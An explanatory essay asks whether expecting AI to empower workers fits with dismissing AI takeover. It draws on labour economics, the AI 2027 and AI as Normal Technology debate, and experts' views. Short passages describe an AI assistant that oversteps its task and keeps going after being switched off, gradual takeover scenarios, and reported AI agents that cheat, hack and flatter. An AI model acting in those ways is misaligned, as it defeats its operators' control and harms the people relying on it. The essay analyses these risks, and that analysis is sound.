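# Whether the view that AI will mainly empower workers fits with serious concern about AI takeover

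## Two claims about AI that are often made together

Two questions about artificial intelligence (AI) are whether it will make workers more capable or replace them, and whether advanced AI systems could slip out of human control and come to direct human affairs. Economists have mostly studied the first question, and researchers in the field of AI safety have mostly studied the second. In public debate, many people answer both at once, saying that AI will mainly help people do more and that talk of an AI takeover is science fiction.

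Jensen Huang, chief executive of the chip maker Nvidia, made both claims in a single interview in January 2026. According to PC Gamer's *Nvidia CEO Jensun Huang critiques 'well respected people'*, he argued that AI would create jobs, because a job is more than the tasks in it. A waiter takes orders, but the job is to give customers a good experience. He also complained that well-respected people had done a lot of damage with an "end of the world narrative". Both opinions may be right, but it is less obvious that either one is a reason to believe the other.

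### Terms

Augmentation is the use of AI to help a person do a task better or do new tasks, with the person still doing part of the work. For example, a teacher might ask a chatbot for three versions of a reading exercise, correct them and then teach the lesson. Automation is the use of AI to do a task in a person's place, as when a shop's website handles a refund request without a clerk. A program that drafts a manager's letters can do both, augmenting the manager's work and automating part of an assistant's job.

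Loss of control means that AI systems act outside what their operators authorised, in ways the operators cannot promptly stop. A small incident would be a household's shopping assistant that was supposed to compare prices but starts placing orders, and carries on after its owner tries to switch it off. AI takeover is the extreme case, in which AI systems gain decisive power over human affairs against human wishes. A rough analogy is a family business whose hired manager gradually acquires the passwords, the bank mandate and the loyalty of the suppliers, until the owner can no longer dismiss him. A takeover would put a whole society in the owner's position, and it need not be sudden. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (Amadori, Behrens and colleagues, 2025) reports expert descriptions ranging from one system that cooperates until it strikes to a slow handover in which AI replaces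 people across economic, political and social roles.

Catastrophic risk is a wider category than takeover risk. It is the chance of harm on the scale of very many deaths or lasting loss of human control, whether from accident, misuse or takeover. If someone started a pandemic with a chatbot's help, that would be a catastrophe but not a takeover, because the AI would have done what its user asked. A person can therefore dismiss takeover and still worry a good deal about catastrophe.

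Strong artificial general intelligence (AGI) comes last. It means AI that can learn, adapt, work autonomously and coordinate at least as well as top humans in virtually everything, faster and cheaper. Asterisk's *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology*, a 2025 joint statement by two groups of writers who disagree sharply about the long run, compares such systems to "humans in the cloud". A human travel agent asked for a ticket to Paris may pick an inconvenient departure, but will not send the customer to London by mistake. Strong AGI would be as dependable as that travel agent, and as the best people in nearly every other line of work. Both groups thought that AI might still fail at tasks like booking a flight at the end of 2029.

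### The two claims

The augmentation claim is that AI will mainly empower workers. The dismissal claim is that AI takeover is not worth serious concern. Each claim needs its own support, but popular writing often uses the same facts to support both.

One example is a July 2026 column in The National, which proposes replacing the term AI with "Amplified Human Intelligence" and predicts that AI will make doctors, engineers and teachers more productive. As evidence, it notes that close to three-quarters of American workers were in agriculture around 1800 and fewer than 2 percent are today, yet the country employs many times more people. It then says that people who forecast an imminent AI takeover tend to know too little economic history. "Takeover" here seems to mean machines taking over the work, and the farm figures are relevant to that. They are not relevant to whether AI could seize power,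 because a threshing machine could not form a plan or resist its owner, so the history of farm machinery offers no test of that fear.

The dismissal claim also varies in strength, sometimes in what one person says within a few days. *They must be doing it for ulterior reasons* (Hong, 2026) reports that Huang told CBS in September 2026 that there was "a 0% chance" of the world ending by 2030. Later that week he said that an estimate by Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of the methods behind current AI, of a 10 to 20 percent chance that AI causes societal collapse was not grounded in science. *Enough predictions* (Scribner, 2026), which quotes this remark, notes that Hinton himself had called such estimates a "wild guess". Huang has a point about the method, but a number without a scientific basis may be too low as easily as too high, and he offered no better basis for his own figure of zero.

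He also called safety concerns legitimate and treated them as an engineering matter. *Don't ship the product* (Dina, 2026) reports that he said laboratories unable to control their models should not ship them, and that he backed the use of auditors. But he rejects the forecast of disaster and the public alarm that goes with it. Someone else could agree that takeover is improbable and still think it worth serious concern, just as homeowners insure against fires they do not expect.

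### The two essays of April 2025

Two long pieces, published twelve days apart, did much to bring together the questions about work and power. The AI Futures Project, a research group led by the former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo, released the first on 3 April 2025. *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025) predicted that superhuman AI would have a larger impact over the next decade than the Industrial Revolution. Its near-future scenario follows a fictional company that uses AI to speed up AI research, and it has two endings, one in which the race continues and one more hopeful.

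On 15 April, the Knight First Amendment Institute published *AI as Normal Technology*, an essay by Arvind Narayanan, a Princeton computer scientist, and Sayash Kapoor. They argued that AI is a tool people can and should keep under control, and that its economic and social effects, however transformative, will take decades to arrive. They expect controlling AI to make up a growing share of people's work as the technology advances.

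*AI 2027* had already drawn a lot of attention by the day the second essay appeared, as Frazier, Kokotajlo and colleagues (2025) noted in *Daniel Kokotajlo and Eli Lifland on Their AI 2027 Report*, a podcast episode released that morning. Both teams later wrote in Asterisk that far more people had read their work than they had expected.

Readers may treat work and power as a package because each essay links the two through a single mechanism. Kokotajlo and his co-authors argue that AI becomes hard to keep up with because one particular job, that of the AI researcher, is automated. Narayanan and Kapoor expect the workers of the future to spend their days supervising AI, so a world of empowered workers is also a world of people in control. A reader who knew only the headline positions could easily conclude that there were two sides, each with its own answer about both work and power.

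### Three forms of the augmentation claim

Narayanan and Kapoor present their thesis as a description of current AI, a prediction about the foreseeable future and a prescription for how to treat the technology. The augmentation claim can take the same three forms, and people who make it often shift between them.

Luis Garicano, an economist at the London School of Economics, made the claim as a description in a 2026 interview, Persuasion's *Luis Garicano on the Economics of Artificial Intelligence*. He said the evidence so far is that AI is "more complementing than replacing", since employment statistics showed no collapse among translators, customer service agents or programmers, the groups where he would have expected the largest effects. Some AI executives have moved towards the same view. *AI Leaders Move Away From Job Loss Narrative* (Mousicos, 2026) reports that Sam Altman, chief executive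 of OpenAI, had expected AI to eliminate more entry-level white-collar jobs by May 2026 than it had. Mustafa Suleyman, who runs AI at Microsoft, said in February that AI would fully automate white-collar tasks within 12 to 18 months, but by June he was saying that he expected it to help white-collar workers with their tasks.

How AI affects workers today has little to do with takeover, because the people who worry about takeover are mostly worried about systems that do not exist yet. In the Asterisk statement, *AI 2027* agrees that until strong AGI arrives, AI is a normal technology and a person whose task it automates will probably be able to switch to another. *AI 2027* and Narayanan and Kapoor both expected offices in 2026 to be full of busy, well-equipped workers. Anyone who thought mass replacement would have begun by now has reason to move their dates back, and perhaps to lower their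 estimate of takeover in the next few years, but little reason to change their estimate for the decades after that.

As a forecast, the claim is that AI will keep increasing what workers can do as it improves. Narayanan (2026), in *What will be left for us to work on?*, a keynote to a machine-learning conference in Seoul, compared knowledge workers to crane operators, who remain in control while the machine does the heavy lifting. This forecast bears on takeover because workers would not remain in control if AI seized power. Someone who puts the chance of a takeover by 2050 at 10 percent cannot consistently put the chance that workers stay empowered until 2050 above 90 percent.

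By the same arithmetic, a forecaster can be very confident that AI will empower workers only after ruling out takeover on other grounds. If the forecast simply assumes that humans stay in charge, using it as evidence that they will is circular. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *When Will They Take Our Jobs?*, objects that most discussions of future employment rest on this assumption, which he calls "magic". Narayanan is more careful than most. He says that his framework holds unless some discontinuity, such as recursive self-improvement (AI doing the research that produces better AI, which then does that research better), makes the future unlike the past. He takes that possibility seriously but gives separate reasons for not worrying about it, and the crane analogy doesn't add to those reasons.

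The claim can also be a recommendation about what to build. Narayanan wants developers to design and train "collaboration agents" differently from automation agents. A novelist may want an assistant that tries unexpected things, whereas a firm that hands over a whole process wants the same result every time. Such advice is not evidence about what will happen. People recommend augmentation only when they think companies might do something else, and someone who fears takeover could give the same advice as a precaution. How reassuring the advice is depends on whether companies follow it.

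In *The future of AI is already written*, Barnett, Besiroglu and Erdil (2025) call the decision between tools that assist workers and full automation "a false choice". The three founded Mechanize, a company that aims to automate work. They argue that agents that fully substitute for workers will be so useful that somebody is certain to build them, and that the only open question is who will do it first.

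### Who holds which pair of views

The two claims do not always go together. People who have recently addressed both questions do not divide neatly into those who expect AI to empower workers and dismiss takeover, and those who expect it to replace workers and fear takeover.

Huang is the clearest example of someone who expects AI to empower workers and dismisses the risk of AI takeover. "AI creates jobs," he said in May 2026. TechRadar's *AI creates jobs* reported the remark along with his complaint about "science fiction stories". He sells the chips the industry runs on, which is a reason to check his arguments but doesn't make them wrong.

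Kokotajlo takes the opposite position. He and his co-authors Eli Lifland and Thomas Larsen told Asterisk that strong AGI will more likely than not arrive within a decade, and all of the statement's authors agree that such systems would be better than people at moving to new tasks as old ones disappear. The three also expect safeguards outside the AI system to fail as AI becomes more superhuman. Safety would then depend entirely on alignment, which means shaping an AI system itself to behave as people intend. Both groups of authors agree that nobody has solved alignment.

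Mowshowitz combines serious concern about AI takeover with some optimism about work. He believes that by default, if AI capabilities keep advancing, humans lose control of the future and quite likely all die. If they avoid that, he sees a good chance that people keep much of their employment through a "Cyborg Era" of mixed human and AI work, which might last 10 to 20 years. His optimism about work is limited to that period. Altman may also hold both views. Hong reports that he has echoed calls from Dario Amodei, head of the rival laboratory Anthropic, to slow the development of the most capable models. But Altman's remark about entry-level jobs describes only what has happened so far.

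No one clearly holds the view in the remaining cell, replacement without fear of takeover, though the Mechanize founders come nearest. In *Life after work* (2025), Barnett and his co-founders expect all human labour to be automated and wages to collapse, perhaps to below subsistence. They still think most people will end up much better off, partly because people also earn income from investments. This assumes, without argument, that human owners will keep their property and be able to enforce their claim to it, which a takeover would put in doubt. *You Better Mechanize* recounts that the company's launch drew scepticism from people worried that AI might kill everyone. Amadori and colleagues call the view that AI will replace workers without a takeover the "replacement doctrine", a family of views that range from partial to near-complete automation and rule out human extinction.

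| | Takes takeover seriously | Dismisses takeover |
|---|---|---|
| **Expects mostly empowered workers** | Zvi Mowshowitz, for a period of perhaps 10 to 20 years and only if humans keep control | Jensen Huang, who still treats safety as a real engineering task |
| **Expects mostly replaced workers** | Daniel Kokotajlo, once strong AGI arrives | No clear holder; the founders of Mechanize come nearest |

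Narayanan and Kapoor fit the grid badly, although people often cite them for the package. They belong in the top row, but they regard superintelligence, as usually conceived, as an incoherent idea, while agreeing in the Asterisk statement that people should treat every AI system as possibly misaligned and should not give it enough power to cause a catastrophe. A person's row also depends on the date. Kokotajlo would belong in the top row for the years before strong AGI, and Mowshowitz would leave it when his Cyborg Era ends.

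So people do hold the augmentation claim without the dismissal claim, at least for a time. This does not show that the combination is reasonable, or settle how much good news about work should reduce concern about takeover. Suppose that labour statistics over the next few years show every profession more productive and better paid with AI than without it. Someone who feared a takeover would have reason to fear it less only if such statistics were more likely in a world where people keep control than in one where they are on the way to losing it. It is therefore an open question whether evidence for the augmentation claim is evidence for the dismissal claim at all.

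## The economic case that AI can make workers more valuable

Huang's point that a waiter's job is more than taking orders is a loose version of a model that labour economists have used for more than twenty years. They treat a job as a bundle of tasks and ask which tasks a new machine takes over, which it makes easier and which it creates. Daron Acemoglu of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), who shared the 2024 Nobel prize in economics, developed an influential version of the model with Pascual Restrepo. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Nobel laureate Daron Acemoglu says AI and liberal democracy share the same crisis*, explains that in their framework automation can displace labour and create work at the same time.

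### From tasks to wages

A bookkeeper for small shops, for example, enters receipts, reconciles accounts, chases late payers and advises the owners about cash. If software took over the receipts, her service would cost less to provide. She could then charge less, and shopkeepers who do their own books might start to hire her, which would raise demand for the tasks she still does herself. Over time, her clients might also want things nobody asked for before, such as an explanation of why their online sales never match their bank balance.

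None of these steps is certain. If shopkeepers do not buy more bookkeeping when its price falls, the bookkeeper loses hours. Whether workers as a group gain depends on total wages across the economy, which equal output multiplied by the labour share. The labour share is the part of income that goes to workers rather than to the owners of machines, buildings and software.

In a hypothetical economy, 100 tasks each earn an equal share of income. People do 60 of them, so the labour share is 60 percent, and if output is 100, wages total 60. If machines take over 10 of the human tasks, the labour share drops to 50 percent, and with output unchanged, wages would drop to 50. But if the machines are so much cheaper that output rises by 25 percent, to 125, workers receive half of that, or 62.5, which is about 4 percent more than before. Output must rise by 20 percent to keep wages at 60. If it rose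 by only 10 percent, wages would fall to 55.

If people then take on 15 new tasks, they do 65 of 115 tasks, and the labour share recovers to about 57 percent. Even if output stayed at 125, wages would be about 71. Bringing the labour share back to 60 percent would take 25 new tasks rather than 15.

The effect on wages depends heavily on whether workers or machines do the new tasks. If machines took those 15 as well, the labour share would be 50/115, or about 43 percent, and wages would fall to about 54. Workers would earn less than at the start, even though the economy would produce a quarter more. The model doesn't predict who will get the new tasks, but strong AGI would probably take them.

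So far, new tasks have mostly gone to people. Acemoglu, Autor and Johnson (2026), in *Building pro-worker artificial intelligence*, note that labour's share of American income rose over the first eight decades of the twentieth century despite a great deal of automation. They think new expert tasks were by far the largest reason. In 2018, more than six in ten American workers had occupational specialties that did not exist in 1940.

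The same history includes periods when workers did badly, and even when total wages rise, some people can lose heavily. In the Industrial Revolution, spinning machines made yarn cheap and so raised the demand for weavers, as the model predicts. Then factories mechanised weaving too, and weavers' earnings fell by two-thirds in the early decades of the nineteenth century. In American manufacturing, the labour share fell from 74 percent in 1981 to 46 percent in 2016. New work kept appearing after 1980, but much of it was professional, technical or managerial, and few of the factory and clerical workers who had lost their tasks had the degrees to do it.

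### Five kinds of technology

Acemoglu and his co-authors, the MIT economists David Autor and Simon Johnson, call a technology pro-worker if it makes human skills and expertise more valuable by expanding what workers can do. This test is harder to meet than it looks, because expertise is well paid only when it is both useful and scarce. American school crossing guards earn around $40,000 a year and air traffic controllers about $145,000. Both jobs prevent collisions, but crossing guards earn less because almost any able-bodied adult can learn their job within three days.

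The three economists sort technologies into five kinds, mostly with examples from the work of electricians.

| Kind of technology | Example | Labour share | Pro-worker? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Labour-augmenting | An electric cable stripper in place of a hand tool | About the same | Ambiguous |
| Capital-augmenting | A lighter and faster electric cable stripper | About the same | Ambiguous |
| Automating | A robot that installs cable | Falls | No |
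| Expertise-levelling | A sensor that lets a medical technician read a patient's blood oxygen | Could rise or fall | Ambiguous |
| New task-creating | Ethernet and fibre-optic networks, which electricians had to learn to plan and install | Rises | Yes |

A better tool for electricians can leave them worse off, because it can lower the price of their work. Suppose an electrician wires one room a day for $100, and a new wire stripper lets her wire two. If all her competitors buy one too and the price falls to $45 a room, she wires twice as many rooms for $90 a day. In this report's terms, the stripper has augmented her, even though she earns less. The claim that AI will augment workers is therefore weaker than the claim that it will make them more valuable.

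Expertise-levelling tools allow people with less training to do what only experts could do before. Measuring blood oxygen used to take one person to draw the blood, another to analyse it and a doctor or nurse to interpret the result. Technicians can now do it with a sensor, which benefits them but may make the experts' skills less scarce. Ride-hailing apps had a similar effect on taxi driving, because drivers no longer needed to know the streets. Many people who had never driven for a living found work through the apps. Acemoglu and colleagues calculate that American taxi drivers and chauffeurs earned 67 percent of the average worker's income in 2000 and 55 percent in 2018.

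Automation can also raise productivity and lower prices, but it makes the expertise it displaces less valuable. Workers seem to understand this. Hollywood screenwriters welcomed word processors, which saved them typing, but in 2023 they went on strike partly over AI, which threatened to make their storytelling skills less valuable.

New tasks are different because nobody already does them, so there are no existing workers to undercut. The paper gives the example of a training tool that teaches aircraft mechanics to maintain spacecraft. The mechanics gain a scarce skill and take work from almost no one. The paper acknowledges that such cases may be rare, and that today's trainees will one day complain about a later version of the tool that trains their competitors faster. For workers to become more valuable, the new task must also require expertise. Amazon created more than 1.5 million jobs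 between 2000 and 2024, but most were in warehousing and delivery, where the necessary skills were common, so pay was low.

They give several examples of AI tools that may pass the test. One is an assistant that Schneider Electric built for electricians and engineers, which suggests repairs and drafts maintenance reports. It reportedly halved the time engineers spend on those reports, but the example includes no data on wages. The best evidence comes from a Chinese delivery platform, where some couriers with impaired hearing could not phone customers to get into locked buildings. After the platform added a chatbot that converted text to speech and speech to text, the gap in customer reviews between these couriers and the others closed, and they went on to perform better than the others. The tool helped them in a job they already had, but it did not create a new occupation.

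Whether AI makes workers more valuable depends partly on what its makers design it to do. One conversational assistant guides custodial workers, some of them disabled, through their tasks and checks the results. The authors guess that the app Amazon uses to hire, monitor and dismiss its Flex drivers is not very different technically. They call the custodial assistant potentially pro-worker because its makers designed it to support workers' autonomy, but they say they cannot predict which kind of design will prevail.

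They think AI in particular suits collaboration because it makes mistakes. A tool that replaces a worker has to be nearly flawless because no one is there to catch its errors, but one that helps a worker can be useful even if it is much less reliable. A stethoscope, for example, often misses things but is still useful to a doctor. This is a good argument about current systems, but it weakens as AI becomes more reliable. How much human work would still be necessary then is a separate dispute.

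### Why companies may underbuild it

Acemoglu and colleagues argue that pro-worker AI is possible and would be valuable, and that companies are building too little of it, but they do not predict that it will prevail. They think AI will probably automate many core roles in customer service, driving, translation, coding and medical diagnosis. At the essay's launch, according to the Hamilton Project's *Event recap—AI + work* (2026), Acemoglu said of new tasks that "this is not the direction that AI is going", and Johnson said that "we are not currently on the pro-worker AI path". Of the three forms of the augmentation claim, the essay makes the recommendation, so anyone who cites it as expert support for the forecast that AI will mainly empower workers has misread it.

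If pro-worker tools raise productivity, it is puzzling that profit-seeking firms do not buy them. The three economists accept that the tools may not work or may not be profitable, but they prefer explanations in which private incentives diverge from the general interest. Managers may automate to weaken a union, or to capture the extra pay that workers get because they are hard to replace. Suppose a product earns $100, of which the owners keep $60 and a skilled workforce gets $40. A machine that makes those workers replaceable might lower the total to $95 but leave the workers with only $20. The owners would then get $75 instead of $60, so they would gain from buying the machine even though it makes the business less productive. Acemoglu and Restrepo have found evidence that firms do aim automation at tasks where workers earn this kind of extra pay.

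Developers also favor automation because the leading companies already know how to build and sell automation software, and start-ups tend to build what those companies will buy. The paper also attributes this focus to an ideology among computer scientists that treats AGI as the field's highest goal. MIT Sloan reports that Acemoglu has called this ambition "the enemy of pro-worker AI", because it draws attention away from designing systems that help people.

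The authors call their view that firms neglect pro-worker tools an informal assessment and say that no authoritative estimates exist, so it is uncertain how much these failures matter. In the Brookings abstract, the market failures "lead to systematic underinvestment", while in the abstract of the working-paper version, *Building Pro-Worker Artificial Intelligence* (2026), they "may lead to underinvestment". The working paper's more cautious wording fits the evidence better.

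Their nine policy proposals aim to change the incentives. Health care and education come first because American governments pay for much of both. Public insurance covers 43 percent of a $4.9 trillion health bill. Public buyers could ask for AI that supports nurses and teachers. The proposals would also even out the tax code, which burdens hiring more heavily than investment in algorithms. Other proposals include stricter antitrust enforcement, research grants and prize competitions, AI specialists inside government, more say for workers, and legal protection for people whose expertise companies use to train AI. They would also loosen occupational licensing, so that a nurse practitioner with good tools could do more of what doctors do.

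Erik Brynjolfsson, an economist at Stanford, made a large part of this case earlier in his paper "The Turing Trap". The name refers to Alan Turing, whose test of machine intelligence was whether a computer could pass for a human. Brynjolfsson thinks engineers and managers have put too much effort into making machines imitate people. The tasks people already do are a small part of what they could do with a machine's help, so copying those tasks is "a very limiting" vision, as he told Reese (2022) in *How to Survive the A.I. Revolution*. Most progress over thousands of years came from doing new things. The trap is a future in which AI makes a few people prosperous and disempowers the rest. Brynjolfsson said policymakers had already put their "thumb on the scale" in favour of automation.

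### Is "pro-worker" a clear category?

The economist Joshua Gans objected that a definition asking for both wider capabilities and more valuable expertise contains a paradox. Expertise is valuable partly because it is scarce, so a technology that spreads capabilities tends to make them cheaper. His best example is education. When few people could read, those who could did very well, and universal schooling ended their advantage. By the logic of the five categories, schooling is only ambiguously pro-worker, but no one says so, and Gans doubts that the three economists believe it.

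Their essay partly answers this. A new task needs skills that are scarce because hardly anyone has them yet, so capability and value can rise together for a time. This is why they put new tasks in a separate category. They also say that "pro-worker" and "socially desirable" do not always mean the same thing, and that a technology that fails their test may still be good. Education could be such a case.

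This reply saves the definition but makes the policy harder to defend. If schooling and blood-oxygen sensors are good even though they fail the test, passing it cannot be the only reason for a subsidy. Gans wants economists to start by showing what the market fails to price, as they did with pollution, and he found no clear connection between the essay's market failures and its proposals. He is too harsh about the tax proposal, which addresses a specific bias. He is more convincing about the difficulty of predicting effects. An AI teaching aid might make good teachers more valuable, or it might allow more people to teach well and so lower teachers' pay. The essay's own verdicts on its examples are often qualified with "might" and "potentially".

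Other critics reject the goal as well as the definition. ITIF, a Washington think tank, does so in *Labor-Displacing Technology Is Good for Labor* (2026). The worked example shows how the title could be true, since workers as a group gained 4 percent from automation before any new task appeared, but only because output rose by a quarter. Acemoglu expects far smaller gains. According to Fortune (2026), he estimates that AI will raise productivity by about 0.55 percent in total over the next decade, and that firms will find it profitable to automate only about 5 percent of tasks in the near term. If the gains are that small, they will do little to make up for lost tasks, and new tasks matter more. His estimates also show that he does not expect AI to transform work quickly, for better or worse.

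### What these economists say about catastrophe

The February 2026 essay is about pay and expertise. It does not discuss AI takeover, but that does not mean its authors dismiss the possibility. They doubt that AGI is close but say that they "cannot definitively reject the AGI thesis", and they want society to prepare for several possible futures. At the launch, Autor spoke of "huge upside" and "huge risk" without saying which risks he meant.

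Brynjolfsson's published worries are mostly about who gets the money and the power. Reese reports Brynjolfsson's view that picturing people and AI as locked in competition distracts from what AI could do. His objection is to where effort goes, and it leaves open how likely a takeover is. In July 2026, he and three colleagues organised a public statement, which Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *We Must Act Now* (2026) announced with the names of sixteen Nobel laureates. The statement warns that AI may become "radically more powerful" within ten years. Its text, given in Axios' *Top economists issue warning on AI's implications* (2026), names only one risk, large-scale job displacement. But it introduces that risk with the word "including", so a signatory could hold almost any view about takeover.

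Acemoglu's emphasis has changed. In an early article, he listed the harms AI was already doing and told readers to "stop worrying about evil super-intelligence". Astral Codex Ten's *Contra Acemoglu On...Oh God, We're Doing This Again, Aren't We?* quotes the article and correctly replies that present harms do not rule out future ones, just as hurricanes today do not rule out climate change causing famine later.

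He made a better argument in *The AI safety debate is all wrong* (August 2024), which the Oman Observer reprinted. He imagined that AGI arrives in 2040 and that AI does not act autonomously before then. In 2039, AI would be almost as capable as AGI, and some company or government would control it. That company or government could already use it to destroy democracy, or could damage democracy merely by pursuing profit. A perfectly aligned AGI a year later would not undo the damage. He concluded that we urgently need institutions that can restrain technology companies and hold governments to account.

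The argument gives a good reason to worry about people with powerful AI, and some of the outcomes he describes would be catastrophes in the sense used here. But it does not make 2040 any safer. He mentions the objection that alignment would matter greatly once AGI existed, but answers only that misuse is the more immediate danger and that AGI seemed "highly unlikely". Misuse could be a danger first and misaligned AGI a danger later. The example also depends on AI staying under human direction until the last moment, which he assumes for the sake of argument.

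By 2026 Acemoglu was treating misaligned behaviour as a fact. In his Social Europe article *Narrow Metrics Teach AI Agents to Cheat, Hack, and Flatter*, he attributed a break-in by OpenAI's agents at Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, to the way laboratories train their systems. *The Acemoglu-Gans Exchange on AI* (Gans, 2026) reports his view that the laboratories may be creating "distorted intelligence rather than superintelligence", and that the right regulation depends on which they are creating. He grants that current models act in ways misaligned with human objectives, but asks whose objectives those are.

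Acemoglu still ranks takeover below other dangers. In an interview about his 2026 book, elDiarioAR's *Daron Acemoglu, Nobel de Economía* quotes him as saying that nothing can be ruled out but extinction is not the main threat. He prefers to frame the problem as "loss of control", by which he means that democratic institutions are losing control to AI because a handful of companies build it to automate work and centralise power. Safety researchers usually use the term for systems that escape their operators. In October, ETV Bharat's *AI Discussion Should Focus On 'Pro-worker' Systems To Avoid Widening Inequality* (2026) reported that he wanted discussion to move from speculative fears about AGI to practical policy.

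Yet he has also signed one of the strongest demands made by people worried about takeover. Hardin (2026), in *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition on Superintelligence*, lists him among those who want to prohibit the development of superintelligence until there is broad scientific consensus that it can be done safely and controllably, and strong public support. His signature does not show how likely he thinks a takeover is. He could have signed because he regards the pursuit of AGI as a plan to displace people from meaningful work, as he described it on X in July 2026. For someone with his views, the prohibition would protect both jobs and human control.

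## The case that AI can be treated like earlier technologies

Acemoglu and his co-authors focus mainly on companies' choices about which kinds of AI to build. Narayanan and Kapoor argue that AI of any kind will take decades to change society, and that fairly ordinary safeguards will be enough to keep people in control of it during that time. They make the most developed case for expecting AI to empower workers while worrying little about takeover.

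The Knight First Amendment Institute essay counts electricity and the internet as normal technologies, so "normal" does not mean unimportant. Narayanan and Kapoor add in *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (2025) that the social effects of AI may be unpleasant and hard to foresee. For example, few people expected that flattering chatbots would feed some users' delusions. They also place their own expectations about labour at the more aggressive end of economists' predictions.

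Their central claim is that AI's benefits and risks arise when people deploy it, much more than when a laboratory makes progress. Many steps separate a laboratory advance from its deployment, and people can intervene at each one.

### From a model to a changed institution

The chain has four stages. In slides about the Knight First Amendment Institute essay, Narayanan describes each stage with an example, a way to measure progress and a list of things that slow it down.

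| Stage | Example | How to measure progress | What limits the speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Invention of new methods | Large language models, the systems behind chatbots | Benchmark tests | Researchers crowd around the same ideas |
| Innovation, which turns methods into products | A code editor with AI built in | Studies of how much the product helps its users | A model may be capable of a task without being reliable at it |
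| Early adoption | Individuals who make simple apps with AI | Surveys | People need time to learn, and errors may be dangerous |
| Adaptation | Software tailored to each user | Economic statistics | Organisations, laws and social norms have to change |

Invention is slower than one would expect from the number of research papers. AI researchers neglected neural networks, the basis of today's systems, for decades because other ideas were in fashion. Narayanan and Kapoor cite a study by Johan Chu and James Evans, who analyzed more than a billion citations in 241 subjects and found that new ideas are less likely to catch on in fields that publish more. If so, AI that writes thousands of AI papers might not produce many new ideas.

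Turning a model into a product takes further work. OpenAI's GPT-4 reportedly scored in the top 10 percent on the American bar exam, but a lawyer's job is different from answering exam questions. Customers also expect software to behave consistently, and language models often don't.

People may not use a product even when it is good. Narayanan told O'Reilly, a technology publisher, in 2025 that reasoning models could do many things that older models could not. About a year after the first reasoning models came out, fewer than 1 percent of ChatGPT's free users and fewer than 7 percent of its paying users were using them on a given day. By August 2024, 40 percent of American adults had used generative AI, but it accounted for only 0.5 to 3.5 percent of working hours.

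Caution slows adoption further where mistakes can kill. The health software company Epic built a tool to predict sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection. It did well in Epic's own tests, but in hospitals it missed two-thirds of cases. One of its inputs was whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics, so it was partly predicting what doctors already knew.

Adaptation takes the longest. Steam-powered factories had one big central engine, and owners who just replaced it with an electric one gained little. They gained much more once they realised that electricity could power many small machines separately and rebuilt their factories to suit. Narayanan expects something similar in business software. If AI could write a complex program from a short description, developers would make a new one for each client, or even each team, instead of selling one program to thousands of firms that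 all have to adjust to it. But he thinks the industry would need decades to reorganise that way.

The later stages also limit the earlier ones. AlphaZero, a game-playing program, learned chess in hours by playing against itself, but self-driving cars took more than two decades because each improvement allowed only a little more driving on real roads, which then supplied the data for the next one. Narayanan and Kapoor expect AI to need this kind of real-world practice for many important tasks, now that it has learned from most of the internet.

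So they expect slow effects even if capabilities advance quickly. They called it strange that interest in their essay rose after the disappointing release of GPT-5 in 2025, since neither a weak model nor a breakthrough would be evidence about whether their view is right.

Scott Alexander, a doctor and co-author of *AI 2027*, and his colleagues replied in the AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* (2025). They think Narayanan and Kapoor look only at the most cautious adopters. A hospital may take years to decide whether to buy a sepsis tool, but its doctors can start using a chatbot right away. They cite a study in which 76 percent of doctors used ChatGPT for clinical decisions. They also argue that self-driving cars took decades mostly because AI learns much less than people do from the same amount of experience. Teenagers learn to drive in a few months, and AI may get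 better at learning from limited experience. Regulators would still want evidence that an AI that learned quickly was safe, so better learning would shorten the delay but not remove it.

A more serious objection is that takeover does not depend on the average adopter. Alexander and his colleagues focus mostly on AI laboratories, governments and armed forces. In a laboratory, very few steps separate developing AI from using it, because the developers are also the users, they are good at using AI and little regulation restricts them. They could use AI to speed up AI research long before most law firms had reorganised around it.

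Narayanan and Kapoor reply that recursive self-improvement would not lead to superintelligence, because the main obstacles to building and deploying powerful AI are outside the system, and AI cannot remove them by improving its own design. *Lab vs. Life*, an outside comparison of the two views, traces the disagreement to where progress happens. In *AI 2027*, superintelligence develops in relative isolation in a laboratory, while Narayanan and Kapoor expect progress to come from constant exchange between research and everyday use.

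The chain is therefore a strong argument about how soon AI will transform hospitals and law firms, but a weaker one about takeover. Laboratories run their models and give them tools before selling them, so a dangerous system could act before any customer adopted it. Narayanan and Kapoor need a further reason to think that such a system could not do much harm.

### Intelligence and power

Their reason is that intelligence differs from power, which they define as the ability to modify one's environment. A mediocre mayor can have a road moved, while a genius in a locked cell cannot. Comparing the intelligence of AI and people therefore reveals little about who would control whom.

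Narayanan and Kapoor count tools as part of human ability. People today can fly and cure infections almost entirely because they have better technology than their ancestors, rather than better brains. Narayanan and Kapoor regard AI as one more such technology, and see no useful sense in which it is more intelligent than people using it.

In the slides, Narayanan sorts the limits on human ability into computational, intrinsic and knowledge limits. Chess is mainly a problem of computation, so a fast machine can far outplay any person, but he thinks most tasks are not like chess. His example of an intrinsic limit is writing, where a thousand times more computation would probably not make a condolence letter a thousand times better. Medical research is limited by missing knowledge, which often has to come from slow experiments on patients.

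People with AI would then remain the most capable actors, but their work would change. Narayanan predicts that most tasks will consist of specification and control. Specification means saying what the AI should do in enough detail that it does the right thing. For example, a clinic manager who asks an AI system to shorten the waiting list must make clear that it may not just delete patients' names. Control means checking and limiting what the system does, and stopping it if necessary. Narayanan cites the Industrial Revolution as a precedent for redefining work this thoroughly. In a June 2026 essay, he and Kapoor apply their framework to software engineering, the occupation that AI has reached fastest.

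Part of this argument is true by definition. *AI is not normal technology*, a 2026 reply on the forum LessWrong, objects that if the unit of comparison is a person plus AI, every improvement in AI counts as an improvement in the person. In chess, for example, world champion Garry Kasparov lost to the computer Deep Blue in 1997 and then argued for years that a person and a computer together would beat the strongest computer alone. According to the reply, this stopped being true around 2013, when the human partner no longer added anything.

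The definition also leaves out the case that worries people who fear takeover, in which an AI does not do what its owner wants and so does not add to the owner's power. AI belongs on the human side of the comparison only if people can control it, so the comparison cannot show that they can.

### Forecasting and persuasion

Narayanan and Kapoor made their view of human limits testable with predictions about two tasks. They predicted that AI would not meaningfully outperform trained humans, particularly teams using simple automated tools, at forecasting geopolitical events such as elections. They predicted the same about persuading people to act against their own self-interest.

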